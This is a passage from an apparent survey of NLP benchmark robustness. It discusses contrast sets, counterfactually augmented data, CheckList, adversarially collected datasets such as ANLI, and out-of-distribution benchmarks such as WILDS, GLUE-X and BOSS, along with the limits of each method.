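The edits might also have made the items harder. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had edited. On IMDb, their scores fell by 0.4 points and the models' scores by 9.6. The drops were 1.2 and 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 and 15.2 on ROPES, and 6.8 and 15.1 on Quoref. Added difficulty could therefore explain nearly half of the models' drop on Quoref but little of it on IMDb.

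They didn't run this check on DROP, where some of the edits deliberately add a step of reasoning. But the model scored higher on those edits (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3). Crowdworkers had usually asked about events in the order they appeared in the passage, so a model could do well on the original questions by relying on that order.

DROP's overall score of 54.2 therefore depends on how many edits of each kind the editors chose to write. It also covers only questions close to the originals, and only the few of those that the editors tried. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a fault in a model but can't confirm that the model has none.

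### The argument comprehension task

In 2019, BERT seemed close to human level on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which requires knowledge of the world. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are assumptions that link the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first supports the claim, and the second would support its opposite.

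Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times with different random starting points. The best run got 77.0% right, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task and 90.9% for people with it. The median run got 71.2%, and five runs learned little from the 1,210 training items.

They then looked for words, or cues, that predict the correct answer. A cue applies to an item if it occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its coverage is the share of items to which it applies, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is correct. Over the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%.

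On the test items alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%. Picking the warrant with "not" where only one warrant has it, and guessing elsewhere, would get about 52% of the test items right, so this word alone can't explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including common words such as "is" and "do" and word pairs such as "will not".

When BERT saw only the warrants, its best run still got 71.2%. Adding the reason raised this to 75.0%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao add the two gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is rough because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. BERT also might not use the same cues when it sees the whole argument, just as the NLI models that could label hypotheses alone still used the premise.

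Niven and Kao built a more direct test by mirroring the dataset. They kept each reason, negated the claim and made the other warrant the correct one. For the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every pair of warrants occurs twice with opposite answers, so any fixed rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. After training on the unmirrored arguments, BERT averaged 50.4%, and its best run scored 53.3%.

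Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". The result fits that conclusion for this model and this small training set. However, they report only accuracy. Consistency, the share of pairs with both items right, would have shown whether BERT kept choosing the same warrant (0%) or was guessing (about 25%).

Mirroring doesn't remove every cue. When the researchers also trained BERT on mirrored items, it did better than chance. They attribute this to word patterns that link claims to warrants.

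Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), who created the task, had already tried mirrored items in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, but only in training. Their neural models then did no better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that models can't solve the task by looking at individual words. Given the later results, the mirrored items more likely removed the word cues that the models would otherwise have learned.

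### Revised data as a test and as training material

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers revise about 2,500 film reviews to reverse the verdict while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. For SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. Researchers call the originals and revisions together counterfactually augmented data.

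A linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. On NLI, BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

RoBERTa did much better on Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, described earlier, getting about 73% of them right. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but the quality of the edits may matter too. For example, to make "A tall person on a bike" follow, one crowdworker wrote an odd premise in which a woman rides her bicycle "in the competition for people above 7 ft".

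The revised reviews also differ in style from the originals, and BERT could tell the two apart 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They seem easier to classify too, because a linear classifier trained on revised reviews got 91.2% of other revised reviews right. The workers often inserted the same few strong words, such as "great" and "best" for praise.

Adding the revisions to the training data is meant to break spurious correlations. A word such as "horror" or "romantic" appears in both versions of a review, so it no longer predicts the review's sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and revised reviews with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. The mixed data raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

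In NLI, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that revised pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The revised pairs could also make models less robust on challenge examples.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to the words that editors leave unchanged. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". The word "two" now occurs with both "entailment" and "contradiction", just as "horror" does with both verdicts. A model trained on such pairs may learn to ignore numbers, and then miss the contradiction when somebody changes "two children" to "three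 children".

A linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature x₂ averages +μ when y = 1 and −μ when y = −1. In the original data, the average of x₂·y is μ. Editing each item to reverse y but leave x₂ alone produces copies in which that average is −μ, so the average over originals and copies is 0. The model then gives x₂ no weight, whether x₂ is a film's genre or the number of children. Joshi and He prove that, under some further assumptions, editing too few of the features that determine the label is worse than not editing at all.

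Their experiments support this. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions in which workers had only inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits involving negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two tests. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples.

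The benefit on MNLI also disappeared with more data or a better model. Revised data beat ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored about the same with revised data (60.2%) as without it (59.7%), and RoBERTa scored lower with revised data (70.0%) than without it (73.8%).

The workers had also reintroduced old artefacts. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the augmented data than in the originals, and training on it lowered accuracy on Naik and colleagues' negation test from 57.5% to 49.6%.

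More varied edits may work better for training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on people's minimal edits. This supports Joshi and He's explanation, though only for sentiment.

### CheckList

Software engineers often test a program by checking how its output responds to chosen inputs, without examining its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach to language models in a method and tool called CheckList. Users list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each:

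- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the answer a certain way or at least not the other way. Adding "You are lame." shouldn't make a tweet's score more positive.

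Invariance tests and many directional tests need no correct labels, because they only compare a model's answers before and after the edit. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore use unlabelled tweets. When they changed place names, Google's commercial sentiment service changed its answer on 20.8% of the tweets, compared with 6.4% for RoBERTa. When they added negative phrases, Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

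An invariance test can't show that either answer was right. A model that calls every tweet neutral passes all such tests.

In the minimum functionality tests, BERT failed on 94.6% of simple neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian". It probably failed so often largely because its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it never learned the neutral label it was tested on. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

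On Quora questions, RoBERTa made no errors in distinguishing "How can I become a biased person?" from the same question about "a person who is not biased". It failed on 88.6% of pairs such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which should count as duplicates. A model that treats any added "not" as a change of meaning would produce this pattern, so the perfect score on the first test isn't evidence that RoBERTa understands negation. (Researchers repeated contrast sets and CheckList on larger models in 2024, and the comparison of benchmarks covers their results.)

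### Replacing nouns in causal questions

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) applies an invariance test to newer language models. It replaces familiar words in questions about cause and effect with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. Yu and Zhou argue that a model's answers shouldn't change if it works from the structure of the question.

The study replaced words in questions from three benchmarks. CLadder has yes/no questions that state the relevant probabilities, and the study replaced the names of their variables, such as "smoking" and "cancer". CRASS has questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects. In these two, the study replaced every noun in the premise, the question and the answer options.

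The nine "frontier" models come from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families and have between 70 billion and about a trillion parameters. None is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Average accuracy fell 29.6 points on CRASS (from 91.6% to 62.0%) and 18.0 points on e-CARE (from 81.1% to about 63%). All nine models lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

These two drops are weak evidence that the models can't reason causally, because the edit probably removes information that the task requires. To take an invented example, people can say what would have happened if a glass had fallen on concrete instead of a pillow, but not what would have happened if an X₁ had fallen on an X₃ instead of an X₂. Yu and Zhou report no human scores on the edited items, so we don't know how many a person could still answer. On e-CARE, models' answers changed from right to wrong more often when the edit had replaced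 more nouns, which is consistent with both lost information and reliance on familiar words.

CLadder is a fairer test because its questions supply the numbers, and the gap there was much smaller. On questions about interventions, the nine models averaged 64.2% before the edit and 57.5% after it, though Hermes-3 improved slightly. Since guessing gives about 50%, the drop still erased about half of their above-chance performance. Results for five smaller models suggest that prior knowledge matters. Their gap averaged 21.3 points on questions about vaccines, where people have strong expectations, and was reversed on questions about water.

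Yu and Zhou also tested the smaller models on CLadder questions whose variables were already invented words, and replacing those words made almost no difference. They take this to confirm that familiar words explain the gap. But the models scored close to chance on these questions even before the replacement, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Some of the CLadder edits are also faulty. One original question gives the alarm's ringing rates for people who do and don't drink coffee, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The edited version still says "drink coffee" in the evidence but asks "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" In another item, X₃ stands for freckles in the evidence, but the final question asks about X₂, which stands for "treatment". Yu and Zhou mention mildly ungrammatical phrases as a limitation and argue that grammar isn't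 the main cause of the gap, but the freckles error is worse than bad grammar because it changes what the question asks.

The nine models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which makes questions that need a calculation harder. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers, had smaller gaps, of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, but the gaps remained when Yu and Zhou excluded those outputs.

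## Test items written to fool a model

Whereas the people who wrote contrast sets avoided looking at any model's answers, other researchers show writers a model's answers and keep only the items that the model gets wrong. The best-known dataset built this way is ANLI, on which deleting nouns lowered scores steeply in the experiments above. Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) because they wanted a benchmark that would last longer than GLUE, which had needed a harder successor within about a year.

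### How ANLI works

A paid online worker sees a premise of several sentences and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label. The model then labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it assigned to each label. If the model predicts the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it predicts a different label, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the item, with a third to break ties. Workers earn a bonus for each item confirmed to have fooled the model.

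One premise is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model predicted "neutral", but the writer and both checkers chose "entailment". The writer suspected that the word "believed" had misled the model.

The development and test sets contain only confirmed failures. The training set also includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked. After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new training items to the old ones and trained a stronger target model for the next round.

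| Round | Target model | Source of premises | Training items | Test items | Attempts that were confirmed failures | Target's test score | RoBERTa after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% | 19.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% | 20.4% | 44.4% |

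The later targets scored above zero because each was a group of RoBERTa models with different random starting points. A randomly chosen member answered each attempt, so an item that fooled one member could still be easy for another.

### Question answering and Dynabench

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues used a similar method for question answering in *Beat the AI* (2020). A worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. The model answers the same question, and a program measures the word overlap between the two answers as an F1 score. If F1 is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. The threshold is low so that workers can't win just because the model's answer is worded slightly differently. For example, if the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins.

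The dataset usually called AdversarialQA consists of questions written to fool three different models, which were trained as targets. The comparison of benchmarks discusses whether a low score on the dataset indicates a shortcut.

Dynabench, a suite of benchmarks, made writing items to fool a model the standard way of collecting test data. Its documentation, quoted in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), argues that "benchmarks saturate" and "benchmarks have artifacts". To address these problems, Dynabench asks a broad range of people to try to fool a reference model.

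### Selecting items by one model's errors

Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, and Dahl agree that the ordinary benchmarks have serious problems, but they argue that collecting a model's failures doesn't fix them. Doing so guarantees that current models will score badly, and it obscures the abilities that the benchmark should measure. They point out that any model that makes errors would score zero on a test made up of those errors, however rare they were.

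Suppose writers produce 1,000 valid candidate items, and the test includes only those that model A gets wrong. The table compares A with three other models.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 candidates | Errors on the 200 items A gets wrong | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| C | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| D | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Models A and B are equally accurate overall, but A scores zero and B scores 50% because the test contains only items that A got wrong. If the test had targeted B instead, A would have scored 50% and B zero. Model C is less accurate than A overall but still scores much higher on the test. Model D makes half as many errors as B overall but gets the same score, because 100 of B's errors are on items that A got right, and the test leaves those items out.

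Bowman and Dahl worry that using test items written to fool a particular target model rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". For example, a researcher could avoid training a new model on any of the text the target model learned from, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

Something similar happened in ANLI. The second round's target scored 19.3% on that round's test, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 32.6%. On the third round, the target scored 20.4% and BERT 33.4%. Both targets were RoBERTa models that did better than BERT elsewhere. The second round's target beat BERT by about 24 points on the first round's test, and both targets beat it by nearly five points on MNLI. BERT's scores on the later rounds are about what guessing among three labels would produce, so guessing would have been enough to beat the targets.

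The method can also remove whole topics from a test. If the target model already handles negation well, few items with negation will fool it, so the test will measure little of that skill even though the task requires it. A later model could then be worse at negation without losing many points.

### How general the weaknesses are

Nie and colleagues reply that the writers found weaknesses of a whole class of models. They note that the RoBERTa groups scored well below chance, although each item only had to fool one member. This is good evidence that the members shared most of their errors. But the members differed only in their random starting points, so the class may be no wider than RoBERTa models with the same training. After comparing RoBERTa with BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, Nie and colleagues conclude that the three have different weaknesses. They suggest using a more varied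 group of targets, which would make the test depend less on any one model.

Adversarial NLI also argues that its items are useful for training. When ANLI data replaced an equal amount of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on the first round's development set and from 27.1% to 42.0% on the third round's. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, whose items were not written to fool a model, hardly changed.

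The benefit carried over to only some of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. Adding ANLI to the rest of RoBERTa's training data raised its score on the number test from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its score on the matched items of the opposites test rose from 81.6% to 85.9%, though "contradiction" is always the right answer on that test. Nie and colleagues also describe ANLI as useful for the negation and word overlap tests, but RoBERTa's scores on the matched items barely changed, going from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and from 67.9% to 67.4% on overlap. The stress tests also have faults, so they can't establish how much ANLI improves a model's general ability.

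Writing items to fool a model may leave out topics the model has already mastered. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist classify all 3,200 development items by the reasoning they require. Numbers mattered in 41% of the first round's items, 39% of the second's and 20% of the third's. Williams and colleagues suggest that the later target models had learned about numbers from earlier rounds, so writers had less success fooling them with items about numbers.

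The change of premises explains the drop better, at least in the third round. Wikipedia introductions usually contain more dates than stories do. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia items from all three rounds but in only 3.5% of the fiction items. The shares for the first two rounds imply that the figure for the third round's 200 Wikipedia items was about 40%, so it hadn't fallen. This part of ANLI doesn't support Bowman and Dahl's concern about coverage, though the concern is reasonable in principle.

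Bowman and Dahl would accept the same procedure for a different purpose, comparing how hard several models are to fool. ANLI's statistics come close to such a comparison. On Wikipedia premises, the share of attempts confirmed to have fooled the model fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. The average number of attempts per premise rose from 3.4 to 6.4 between the first two rounds, though raising the limit from five to ten must have contributed. Unlike the test scores, these figures show the later target models improving. They are only a rough guide, because the writers' pay increased between rounds and they may have become more skilled.

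### Cues in the hypotheses

A writer can easily fool a model that depends on a familiar cue by pairing the cue with a label it doesn't usually accompany. Nie and colleagues found that the old cues no longer worked. A version of RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing.

But the writers also had habits that showed in their hypotheses. When the hypothesis-only model was trained on ANLI as well as the other data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. The full model, which also saw the premises, did much better on the first round but scored only 48.9% and 44.4% on the other two. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the later test sets are too hard for current models to beat a hypothesis-only baseline. It could also mean that much of the full model's above-chance score came from cues in the hypotheses,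 although a strong baseline alone can't prove this.

To see whether models learn the habits of individual writers, Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set. RoBERTa, trained on ANLI, scored 49.7% on items by these writers and 53.7% on the whole test set, and BERT scored 44.2% and 49.3%. The researchers call the differences negligible. However, RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored about the same on both (31.4% and 31.1%), which suggests that the reserved writers' items weren't harder in themselves. The gap of four or five points probably comes from the models learning how particular people write.

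### Scores since 2020

Williams and colleagues cite an early result in which GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, did little better than chance on ANLI. In 2024, *Lost in Inference* tested six pretrained models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 405B. None got more than 70% of the third round's development items right, even with solved examples in the prompt.

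When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models in November 2026, those that answered directly averaged between 51.4% and 75.2% on intact items over the three rounds. Qwen3.8-27B scored highest, followed by GPT-4o at 71.4%. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa model, trained on ANLI in 2019, reached 56.1% in the same comparison, a higher score than two of the newer models. The researchers had not fine-tuned any of the newer models for the task, and a preference for one answer may have lowered some of those models' scores.

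Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, scored 77.9% on a sample of 400 items per task. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points either way, so its lead over Qwen could be due to chance.

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six small and mid-sized open models on ANLI's third round. Without examples, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. Solved examples raised the best score to 66.8. On the question answering data from *Beat the AI*, F1 ranged from 38.4 to 56.4 without examples and reached 68.5 with them. Phi-4 gained almost 24 points from 51 short examples. Some of that gain may come from learning to give short answers, because F1 penalises extra words. The best scores are also slightly inflated, since Perez and colleagues report the most successful of several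 prompt lengths.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the improvement on ANLI, at least for the models that researchers could check. *Lost in Inference* trained two models from scratch and searched their training text for sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched ANLI items. Almost every item had a match, probably because so many premises come from public sources. But there was no convincing evidence that the matches raised the scores.

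The higher scores show that newer models can correctly label many pairs that people could agree on but that fooled BERT or RoBERTa. They don't measure how much better the newer models are at NLI in general. Only BERT and RoBERTa were targets, so the comparison favours the newer models, as it favoured B over A. Comparing two new models is fairer, because neither was used to choose the items. Even then, the test leaves out items that the old targets got right, so it misses any new kinds of error on them.

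World knowledge probably also accounts for some of the improvement. The linguist judged that about 60% of the items require reasoning beyond what the text states, and about a quarter of those in the last two rounds require common facts. In one item, a motorcyclist hits a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The label is "entailment" because lampposts don't normally move. A model that knows more about the world will do better on such items even if it's no better at avoiding shortcuts.

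Grok 4.7 also scored higher on ANLI than on MNLI, where it got 71.8%. ANLI was much harder than MNLI for RoBERTa, but items that people wrote to fool RoBERTa may not be especially hard for a model with different weaknesses.

### Errors and disagreements in the labels

Keeping only the items a model gets wrong also collects bad labels, because a correct answer looks like a failure when the writer's label is wrong. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.3% of attempts. About 38% of the apparent failures didn't pass the check, and in the second and third rounds about half didn't. As the model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so the writers' mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent failures.

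The checks seem to have caught most mislabelled items. The linguist disagreed with 3.3% of the labels in the first round's development set, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third, and thought that about another 3% of items had more than one reasonable answer. This was mainly one person's judgement, though, and Williams and Kiela had also helped to create ANLI.

Ordinary readers disagree more often. The checkers' labels matched the writer's 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, similar to the figures for SNLI and MNLI. These are the closest figures to a human score that Nie and colleagues report, but a model can score higher, since it can match the majority more often than any one person does. Agreement on the development and test sets, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 to 0.72, implies that the first two checkers both accepted the writer's label on only about 70% of the items and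 that the rest needed a third opinion.

A few labels have also gone out of date. One hypothesis in the second round is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The premise mentions a 2004 film and a 1978 film with the same name, so in 2019 the right answer was "entailment". In 2026 the films are 22 and 48 years old, and a model that calculates their ages from today's date will be marked wrong.

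## Test data taken from other sources

Researchers can also test a model on an existing dataset for the same task that comes from a different website, period or group of writers. For example, the MNLI paper reports how a network trained on MNLI performed on genres absent from its training data and on SNLI. Much of this text is more natural than the sentences in HANS or ANLI because its writers weren't trying to expose a weakness in a model, but for the same reason it may not expose one.

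### New reviewers and minority groups in WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as tumour images from a new hospital. They wanted to complement benchmarks whose shifts are artificial, such as recoloured images of digits, because a model that handles artificial shifts may still fail in real use.

They treat the data as a mixture of domains. A domain d might be one hospital or one reviewer, and it has its own distribution P_d of items. The training distribution is then

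P_train = Σ q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of the training data that comes from domain d. The test distribution mixes the domains in different proportions. Some test domains may be missing from the training data, as with a new hospital, or they may be present but rare.

Two of the ten datasets contain ordinary English. One has 539,502 Amazon product reviews by 2,586 reviewers, and a model must judge the sentiment of reviews by people whose writing it hasn't seen. The other, CivilComments, has 448,000 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Combining eight demographic identities with the two labels gives 16 groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

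If comments that mention Christians are toxic more often than other comments in the training data, a model that relies on the mention may wrongly label "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses" as toxic. When harmless comments about Christians are rare, such errors hardly affect the average score, but they do affect the worst-group score because, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, the minority group consists of the items on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

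On all ten WILDS datasets, standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods for handling shifts didn't close the gap. But Koh and colleagues had made a large drop a condition for including a dataset. They left out shifts that barely lowered scores, including Amazon reviews split by product category or date and Yelp reviews split by user or date. WILDS therefore can't show how often a change of source lowers accuracy substantially. The omitted datasets suggest that such changes often have little effect on sentiment classification.

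### GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps GLUE's training data but takes its 13 test sets from other popular datasets with matching labels. For example, a model trained on GLUE's film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

Among the 16 pretrained models in the paper's results, RoBERTa-large did best, averaging 86.6 on GLUE and 65.1 on the outside test sets. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest outside score, 56.5, and averaged 78.9 on GLUE. The paper gives the average decrease as 23.41%, but the decreases in its table range from 25% to 28%, or 20 to 23 points.

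Some of this drop probably comes from treating labels as equivalent when they mean different things. The outside tests for models trained on Quora Question Pairs include RTE and HANS, which are entailment datasets. "The actor and the doctor danced" entails "The actor danced", but the two sentences aren't paraphrases, so a model that has learned the Quora task correctly will label them as non-paraphrases and be marked wrong. RoBERTa-large scored 59.4 on the outside tests for Quora and 95.0 on those for film reviews, where the training and test tasks are the same.

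### How BOSS chose its test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that earlier studies had mostly picked test sets for their popularity. Researchers often paired IMDb with SST, for instance, although both consist of film reviews. Their own benchmark, BOSS, follows three rules:

1. The training set should be large and varied enough to teach the task.
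2. The test sets should come from different kinds of source and have dissimilar content.
3. Among the remaining candidates, the one on which a trained model loses the most accuracy takes priority.

The similarity scores come from SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. Each dataset is represented by the average of the vectors of all its texts. The similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their averages, scaled so that identical averages score 100. The similarity between IMDb and SST is 84.6.

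Seven datasets were considered for sentiment analysis. Two were ruled out as training sets because they had no neutral reviews, and two more because they were too small. Amazon was chosen over Yelp because its reviews cover 29 product categories. T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, was then trained on the Amazon reviews and tested on all seven datasets.

| Dataset | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of the Amazon-trained model |
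|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent (partly written to fool models) | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 |

Yuan and colleagues chose DynaSent, SemEval and SST. DynaSent is the second most similar dataset to Amazon in the table, though they describe it as dissimilar, and the model's accuracy is lowest on it. IMDb is much less similar, yet the model did better on it than on Amazon, partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews to misclassify. Similarity of content is a poor guide to difficulty here, so the third rule probably shaped the benchmark more than the second.

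Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests made of one model's errors also applies to BOSS's third rule. It applies less strongly there because BOSS selects whole datasets and keeps the items that T5 gets right.

The next table shows how fine-tuned models scored on all five tasks. The scores are F1 for the last two tasks and accuracy for the others. In named entity recognition, a model marks the names in a text and labels each one with the kind of thing it refers to.

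| Task | Training set and score on it | Test sets and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 |
| NLI | MNLI 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER 48.0, WNUT 45.5 |
| Question answering | SQuAD 93.1 | AdversarialQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 |

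Some of these test sets are not natural shifts. DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA contain items that people or programs made to fool a model, and GPT-3 generated the text of ToxiGen and WANLI. The natural sets can be hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, each premise in ContractNLI is an entire contract. Two larger models not trained on MNLI both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, probably because each gave the same answer to every item. If so, the MNLI-trained model, which scored lower, did worse than a constant answer would.

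Prompted models did better than fine-tuned models on most of the outside test sets, and worse on the distributions the fine-tuned models were trained on. GPT-3.5-turbo, given solved examples, scored 77.2 on DynaSent and 49.5 on ANLI, but only 68.1 on MNLI, one of the training distributions. Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of these datasets were in its pretraining data. The comparison also favours GPT-3.5-turbo because Yuan and colleagues chose test sets that a fine-tuned T5 did badly on.

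### Accuracy on the line

All these comparisons measure the gap between two scores, but models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that they could often predict one accuracy very precisely from the other.

They trained many kinds of model on the same data, tested each one in and out of distribution, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The fitted line is

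Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy should get about 69% out of distribution, and one with 97.7% should get about 93%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 4, although both models lie on the line. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that a model does better out of distribution than expected from its in-distribution accuracy.

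A better measure is effective robustness, the amount by which a model's OOD score exceeds what the line predicts. If the line predicts 69% out of distribution for a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy, and the model gets 75%, its effective robustness is 6 points. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies this measure to text and fits the line to fully fine-tuned models.

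The line fit the image results closely, explaining 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the same line.

There are exceptions. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy on tissue slides, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Pretraining also sometimes changed the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, as it did for wildlife photographs.

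### How well the line holds for text

Miller and colleagues tested images and 3D objects. For text, they only cite earlier research in which models' scores on new SQuAD test sets lay almost perfectly on a line. Those researchers closely followed SQuAD's original procedure, so the shifts were mild.

GLUE-X covers larger shifts. Yang and colleagues report that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are linearly related in most cases for text classification, but inversely related for generative models such as T5. Their overall averages don't show that inverse relation, since larger T5, BART and GPT-2 models did better on both GLUE and GLUE-X. Across all 16 models, the two averages have a correlation of about 0.96, and a straight line through them predicts each GLUE-X average to within 1.4 points. They also rank the models by robustness, but differences in GLUE performance account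 for most of the differences in GLUE-X scores.

Results on BOSS are more varied. Yuan and colleagues found three patterns when they changed in-distribution performance by varying model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of parameters they trained.

In the most common pattern, OOD scores rose linearly with in-distribution scores but more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved. This pattern appeared for sentiment, named entities and most of the toxicity tests.

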